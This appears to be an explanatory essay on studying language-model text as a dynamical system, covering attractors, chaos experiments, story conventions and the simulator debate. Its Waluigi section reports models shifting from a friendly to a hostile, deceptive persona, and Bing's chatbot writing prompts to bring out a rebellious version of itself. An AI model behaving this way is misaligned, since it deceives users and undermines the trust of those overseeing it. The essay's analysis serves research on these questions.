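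The cycle persisted at higher temperatures, when each round used a prompt chosen at random from four, and when four different models took turns. Wang and colleagues also edited 5 percent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. When the model was given the previous two versions and had to differ from both, it settled into a cycle of three.

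They attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that is more likely to produce certain wordings will return to them. Translating a text back and forth gave a similar cycle, as did repeatedly polishing a text.

The disturbed texts kept returning to the cycle, which is good evidence for attractors but not evidence about the autoregressive loop. Each round starts from a fresh prompt that contains only the latest version, so one step of this system is a whole paraphrase and the state doesn't include earlier versions. Whether a cycle appears also depends on the distance measure. The versions in a cycle mean roughly the same thing, so a sentence embedding would put them close together and show almost none of the movement that edit distance shows between two states, so there may be no visible cycle in Jan K's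 space of meanings.

People have since used the word "attractor" for whole conversations. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor in conversations between two copies of the model. If this is an attractor, it is one of meaning rather than wording, because two conversations can drift to the same theme without sharing a sentence.

### Small differences in a chain of reasoning

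Testing for chaos requires a smaller change than replacing a word. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a tiny random vector to the prompt embeddings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They then let the model continue greedily from both the original and the altered embeddings. This deals with two of the obstacles, because the initial difference is tiny and greedy decoding adds no randomness. They compared the texts using sentence embeddings and hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token on the way to a prediction.

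The distance did not grow exponentially. In about 90 percent of the pairs, both versions at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could even shrink. Then the remaining difference changed which of two almost equally likely tokens was chosen. After that, the two versions had different text as input, and the distance grew quickly. An exponential curve fitted these jumps so poorly that Jaca and colleagues could give no reliable overall exponent. They proposed counting the tokens before the texts first differ instead.

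They also limited how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the two versions never separated. With a very short attention window, they separated almost at once. With a medium window, they never separated, because the altered prompt passed out of the window while the new text was still identical. With a long window, they did separate, but later than with the very short one.

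Jaca and colleagues conclude that the model works near the edge of chaos. Their measurements show strong sensitivity to small changes, but not chaos in the strict sense. Any system that has to pick one of two nearly tied options is sensitive at that moment. A greedy model with a finite window also can't follow a chaotic path, which never repeats. It has only finitely many contexts and no randomness, so it must eventually return to one of them and repeat itself forever.

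Neither Jaca and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues cite the 2023 post. They share its vocabulary because all three borrow from dynamical systems theory.

### Chaos behind a repeating text

Having to pick a token undermines the exponent. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided this step by feeding the model an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If "phone" has a probability of 60 percent and "file" 10 percent, the next input is mostly "phone" with a little "file" mixed in. Some recent reasoning methods, such as Soft Thinking, work in a similar way. Jones also kept the prompt fixed and let each new vector replace the last, so the context never grew.

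This leaves a fixed rule that turns one vector into the next, and the standard methods work on such a rule. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied most closely, each vector has 896 numbers. Jones ran a second copy from a point a millionth away and, after every step, moved it back to that distance while keeping the direction of the separation. The average growth per step gives λ, and resetting the distance keeps it well below its maximum.

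Chaos does occur here. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed push to the network's internal state, and found regions of chaos next to regions of repeating text in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most models became chaotic at some temperatures without steering. In four long scans without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. At a high enough temperature, the rule provably brings all starting points to a single state. As the temperature nears zero, the rule approaches greedy decoding, which repeats.

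In one region, the model repeats a loop of three steps. As the steering changes, the loop doubles to six steps, then twelve, and so on past 768, on the way to chaos. Each interval between doublings is shorter than the one before. The last ratio between intervals that Jones measured was 4.6688, close to Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692, which this ratio approaches in a large class of simple equations that become chaotic in the same way.

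These experiments also give a clear example of two attractors. With the same model, prompt, steering and temperature, one starting vector led to most likely tokens that spelled "is it is it", while another led to "The existence", paragraph after paragraph.

The oddest result is that the most likely tokens can repeat in a fixed cycle while their probabilities vary chaotically. Along one line of temperatures Jones found 182 chaotic settings, and in 65 of them the sequence of most likely tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps. In the strongest case λ was 0.091 per step, so a small difference grew tenfold in about 25 steps. The same seven tokens kept repeating, but their margins over the alternatives never settled. At the last position the most likely token was a double line break, and its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

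Someone who saw only the text would call this an absorbing loop, which is a difficulty for metasemi's plan to infer the laws from the output alone. The difficulty arises only with continuous feedback. In ordinary generation only the text carries over, so two runs with the same text so far have no hidden difference that could grow. Farid still lists the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation as unmeasured.

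## Story conventions as laws, and how the programme was received

Attractors and exponents can describe any system that changes over time. Jan K also proposes laws that hold only for text, because they come from people's habits in writing and speech. A model trained on human writing should have picked up these habits, so someone who knows them should be able to guess how a text will continue.

### Two bottles of wine

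Suppose a prompt mentions two bottles of wine on a table. Jan K thinks the model is unlikely to write later that there are three. Three would be logically consistent with the prompt, since a table with three bottles also has two. But a speaker who knew of three and mentioned only two would be giving less information than the listener needs, which breaks what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. Grice's other maxims are to say only what you believe and have evidence for (quality), to be relevant (relation) and to be clear and orderly (manner). By the maxim of quality, if a trusted friend in the story says that it's raining, the next paragraph is unlikely to describe sunny weather.

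Chekhov's gun is the rule that a gun shown in the first act of a play must go off in a later one. By this rule, the wine should matter later in the plot. Jan K suggests using the rule to steer a model. To study quarrels, for example, someone could include in the prompt an object that is likely to lead to one.

A playwright who hangs a gun on the wall usually knows how the play will end. When a language model generates a story, whether a glass of wine is poisoned, for example, may be undecided until a random draw settles it. Jan K compares this to lazy rendering, in which a computer game draws a room only when the player looks into it. For a model, Chekhov's gun may mean only that mentioning a gun makes a later shot more likely. The resulting story can still look planned. One LessWrong commenter described long stories written with GPT in which early threads resolved much later, in unexpected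 ways, as if someone had intended it all along.

The seminar's participants had a practical reason to care about plots, since they hoped to build simulations that reliably produce useful research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. An obvious prompt describes a group of brilliant and determined alignment researchers and has the model write their solution. Jan K warns that the model may follow the conventions of drama and tragedy instead, and write a solution with a flaw that the heroes overlook, leading to a misaligned superintelligence. The user might overlook the flaw too.

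This example also shows that the laws can explain opposite outcomes. If the fictional researchers succeed, the maxim of relation explains it, because the prompt mentioned their brilliance for a reason, and if they fail, the conventions of tragedy explain it. Jan K had complained that "the training data implies it" is a poor explanation because it fits every text a model could produce. The story laws have the same defect until someone specifies how strong each one is and in which kinds of text it overrides the others.

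### What would count as a test

One could have a model write thousands of stories from a prompt with the two bottles and thousands more from the same prompt without them, then count the quarrels in each set. Jan K did not run this experiment, but the post includes a good reason to give little weight to a difference between the counts. The statistician and psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the fact that everything correlates with everything else to some degree. Wine is associated with dinner parties, romantic dates, celebrations and alcoholism, and each of these is associated with quarrels a little more or a little less than average. Jan K expects the problem to be worse in text than in the physical sciences, because metaphor and loose association also connect things in a text.

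The problem is worse because samples of generated text are so easy to produce that even small differences can be statistically significant. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of stories without wine contain a quarrel and 22 percent of stories with wine do. With 10,000 stories of each sort, the difference is about three and a half standard errors, which easily passes the usual tests of significance. Stories with and without a bowl of fruit might also differ significantly.

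So the law has to predict more than a difference. Chekhov's gun implies, for instance, that the bottles should matter more when the prompt describes them at length than when it lists them among the furniture, and that they should matter in a play but not in an inventory of a house. It would also help to compare the model's stories with human ones that open the same way. If the bottles return equally often in both, the law is a fact about literature that the model has learned, though it still helps predict what the model will write. If the rates differ, that would be a discovery about the model.

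Jan K sees a "saving grace" in natural abstractions, the idea that a small set of variables often captures most of what matters about a situation. Genre might be such a variable for stories, but someone would first have to find these variables.

Jan K describes the laws as rules of thumb that circumstances can overturn. A con artist, for example, breaks the maxim of manner on purpose. The post therefore warns against relying on the laws in safety-critical applications, but adds that doing so may in some sense be inevitable if people build transformative AI with deep learning. If so, that is a reason to worry about deep learning, since the laws would be no more dependable.

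### Does the text show enough?

One commenter doubted that generated text was the right place to look. In physics, simple rules produce complicated patterns, and people need help understanding the patterns. In a language model, the rule itself is extremely complicated, and the resulting behaviour may not be much more complicated. If so, the commenter argued, researchers should study the network rather than treat it as a black box. The commenter thought Lyapunov exponents might become nice tools and that the dynamics should look simpler in the right space of meanings than in tokens, but expected no deep insight into AI cognition from this approach. metasemi, for one, had never meant it to replace the study of the network.

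The commenter allowed for an exception. At the time, most of the cognitive work happened inside a single run of the network, but that might change if models relied more on written chains of thought or on exchanges with other models. It did change. Reasoning models now write at length before they answer, and in the experiment by Jaca and colleagues a single different token could send the rest of the reasoning elsewhere. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) starts from the opposite judgement to the commenter's, namely that studying single components such as attention heads gives little insight into how meaning shifts over many steps of reasoning. It models the hidden state of each sentence, h, as a drifting, jittering point:

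dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

Here μ is the drift, dW is random noise, B sets the size of the noise, and Z is the unobserved regime the reasoning is in. Since h has more than 2,048 dimensions in most models, the paper works in a smaller space that keeps much of the variation. This is a theory of trajectories, but using it requires access to the network.

The exception covers only the reasoning that a model writes down. If a model can solve a hard problem without visible steps, its text will contain little more than the answer, and no law of text will show how the model got there. The commenter's objection would then still apply in full to hard problem-solving. It is weaker against the study of stories, loops and long conversations, where the aim is to explain the text itself.

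Another commenter pointed out that even a story's text leaves out most of the story. A writer can imagine a princess in a blue dress and never mention its colour, so the text would be a rendering of the state and not the state itself. The commenter then corrected this picture, because the colour need not be settled in a model. Many stories may still be possible, and each new sentence rules some of them out. If someone asks about the dress and the answer is blue, the exact shade is still undecided.

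Jan K's account is nearly the same. A footnote uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea of possible worlds to describe the simulator as generating all the worlds consistent with the starting conditions. But the commenter added a case in which the model has written that the princess's dress is blue, and the user then calls it red. No princess fits both statements, yet the model still has to continue the text. The commenter concluded that GPT can act as a simulator but isn't one.

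The difficulty mostly disappears if the open possibilities include who wrote the text as well as what happened to the princess. People often misremember details such as a dress, so an ordinary author could write a text that contradicts itself.

### Predictor or simulator

Ryan Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, argues for dropping the word "simulator", mainly because a model can remain uncertain about who wrote a text. Greenblatt gave an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, the opening of a news story in which the US senator John McCain is seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. A few quick samples suggested that the model assigned a probability of about 90 percent to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. After many more tokens that probability might reach certainty, but the model presumably still couldn't identify the staff writer or the publication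 date. The model computes a probability distribution over everything that could have produced the text so far, and Greenblatt thinks "predictor" describes this better.

A commenter replied that they had always understood a simulator to cover a distribution over worlds, which narrows as the prompt adds information. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct reading of janus's essay, apologised for making "such a narrow pedantic point", and granted that the essay had probably improved people's thinking on LessWrong on average. Another commenter defended the term "simulator", arguing that "predictor" blurs the line between the model and its characters and leads people to ask whether GPT is an agent that wants to minimise its prediction error.

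In the same comments, Greenblatt also objected to treating the text as a state that evolves. Any random process is Markovian if its state includes its whole history, so the property is true of a language model but uninteresting. The same applies to semiotic physics, where taking the whole context as the state fixes Jan K's definitions but doesn't help us learn anything about language. The commenter who had proposed the idea conceded that any interesting structure must come from imitating training data that has such structure.

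The other problem in Greenblatt's post, which matters more here, is that a model can be very good at predicting text and very bad at writing it. For example, a good model could have an extra token in its vocabulary that never occurs in the training data. The model gives this token a probability of 1 percent at every step and repeats it forever once it has appeared. This makes the model's predictions of human text only slightly worse, because each correct token loses a hundredth of its probability. But a 1,000-token text written by the model will contain the extra token with a probability of 0.99996. The model could do anything else after the token first appears, and its score on human text would be the same.

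In some cases the flaw carries almost no penalty. Suppose each training text begins with a 30-token cryptographic hash of the next 30 tokens, which are random. A hash is easy to compute from the original but practically impossible to reverse. A model reading such a text could check that the hash matches the tokens after it. When it writes its own text, it has to produce the hash first and then can't find 30 tokens that match. It could recognise its own writing by the mismatch, and its training would not constrain what it did next.

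Greenblatt cites models getting stuck in repetition at temperature 1 as practical evidence, though without much confidence in this reading. Farid's GPT-2 texts did not loop at that temperature, but they were only 200 tokens long, and Greenblatt was thinking of texts of a few thousand.

If generated text does drift away from human text, a theorist can't assume that principles drawn from human writing, such as Grice's maxims or Chekhov's gun, still hold ten pages into a generated story. Someone has to read the story to check. Greenblatt's argument against the simulator frame is therefore also a rather good argument for metasemi's method.

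In July 2024 a reader of *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed its remark that nobody seemed to disagree with "Simulators". The reader's list of dissenters included Greenblatt, Beth Barnes, Habryka, who had called the core thesis wrong, and Turner, who thought that talk of simulating "can often give a false sense of understanding". "Semiotic physics" also contained faulty propositions. A month after it came out, a mathematician who was undecided about simulator theory wrote that they would be embarrassed to show the post to others and admit to taking it seriously.

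### The Waluigi effect

The idea of attractors reached many more readers through Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), which argued that once developers have trained or prompted a model to have some good trait, it becomes easier to bring out the opposite trait. The name comes from Waluigi, Luigi's scheming counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. *Thoughts on the Waluigi effect* lists several reasons to expect this, some of which are story conventions like Jan K's. Stories with a protagonist often have an antagonist. If a forum has a banner forbidding a topic, you'd expect the topic to come up there.

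The same commentary distinguishes this effect from a bolder claim that the villains are attractors, which it calls the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture. Nardo argues that a villain can pretend to be good for any length of time, so good behaviour never rules out the villain, while one wicked act rules out the hero. A conversation can therefore switch from Luigi to Waluigi but not back.

A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect* doubted the argument and thought it would fail for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by the evidence. An example with invented figures shows why it might. Suppose a model gives a 10 percent chance that a friendly character is a villain in disguise, and a villain has a 5 percent chance of dropping the disguise each turn. Each friendly turn is evidence against a hidden villain, and after 50 of them the chance of one is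 below 1 percent. However long the conversations run, a villain emerges in no more than 10 percent of them, and the character stays friendly permanently in the rest.

But if the model's context holds only the last 50 turns, the probability it assigns to a hidden villain stops falling after 50 friendly turns, and a villain eventually appears in every conversation. With these figures, a conversation that has stayed friendly for 50 turns would stay friendly for more than 2,000 further turns on average. Another commenter recalled that waluigis emerged sooner than GPT-3's context window alone would explain. The argument also assumes that one can split a model's predictions into a weighted mix of characters. Another LessWrong post objected that there are many ways to do this, and that without a reason to prefer one, the theory is ill-defined, arbitrary or trivial.

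As evidence, one reader reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, after reading about the effect, wrote prompts that would bring out a rebellious version of itself. This is relevant to how easily a model finds the opposite of a trait, but not to whether the opposite is an attractor. Testing that would require measuring how hard it is to move a model from friendly to hostile and how hard it is to move it back.

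### Influence and rediscovery

"Semiotic physics" ends by announcing the next article in the *Simulator seminar sequence*. The article, on "evidential simulations", was to cover what simulated things are and how circumstances overturn the story laws. No post with that title seems to have followed.

The clearest case of influence is *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024). In a footnote, Marks credits Kirchner and colleagues with the view of a simulation as a dynamical system, but most of the paper's mathematics comes from Cartesian frames, which are tables that pair each option of an agent with each way its environment could be. The web address of *Towards Computational Semiotics* is weaker evidence of influence. Nardo thanks janus for comments on Nardo's post and promises to explain "semiotic" phenomena in language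 models, which connects the post to janus's circle but not specifically to Jan K's post.

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and founder of Wolfram Research, arrived at a similar idea in a February 2023 essay on how ChatGPT works. He pictured a text as a path through a space of linguistic features and asked whether "semantic laws of motion" limit which paths keep the text meaningful. When a reader pointed this out, metasemi called it exactly the same as semiotic physics. Wolfram, however, looked for the answer to this shared question in the network's internal numbers. He plotted GPT-2's path as it completed a sentence and thought the result looked like a mess. An early draft of *Semiotic physics* mentions his older theory that simple computational rules could generate our universe, so he may have influenced the seminar, though there is no sign that it influenced him.

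The idea of text as a path through a space is older than language models. In 2006 the physicists and linguists Alvarez-Lacalle, Dorow, Eckmann and Moses slid a window of about 100 words along books and followed the path its contents traced through a space of concepts. The direction of the path stayed correlated over long stretches of text. They attributed this to the books' hierarchy of volumes, chapters and paragraphs.

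Kelly (2026), in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, gives the fullest philosophical case for studying trajectories and cites neither janus nor Kirchner. Kelly argues that the usual accounts of a language model, as a next-token predictor, as a set of circuits or as something with beliefs, have no vocabulary for asking whether a mode of behaviour is harder to leave than to enter. Kelly proposes to measure this with an asymmetry coefficient,

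A = R_out / R_in

where each R is the smallest push to the model's internal state that gets it out of or into the mode. Four explanations of why modes persist predict different results:

| Explanation | Predicted A | How the model leaves the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Each token simply follows from the context | About 1 | Smoothly |
| Alignment training reinforced some modes | Above 1, only for modes such as refusal | Smoothly, with more resistance |
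| Text already written reinforces itself | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The mode is an attractor | Above 1, even for neutral modes such as verbosity | Suddenly, past a threshold |

Applying this to friendliness and hostility would come close to a test of Nardo's conjecture. Kelly has not run it and says existing evidence doesn't establish that attractors of this kind exist.

Path dependence is the measure Kelly trusts most. It means that a model is harder to dislodge from a state if it got there by one route than by another. But in ordinary generation the route is the text, so two runs that took different routes may differ simply because their contexts differ. A real effect could appear only if an earlier push had left traces in the activations that the program stores between steps, and the experimenter would have put those traces there.
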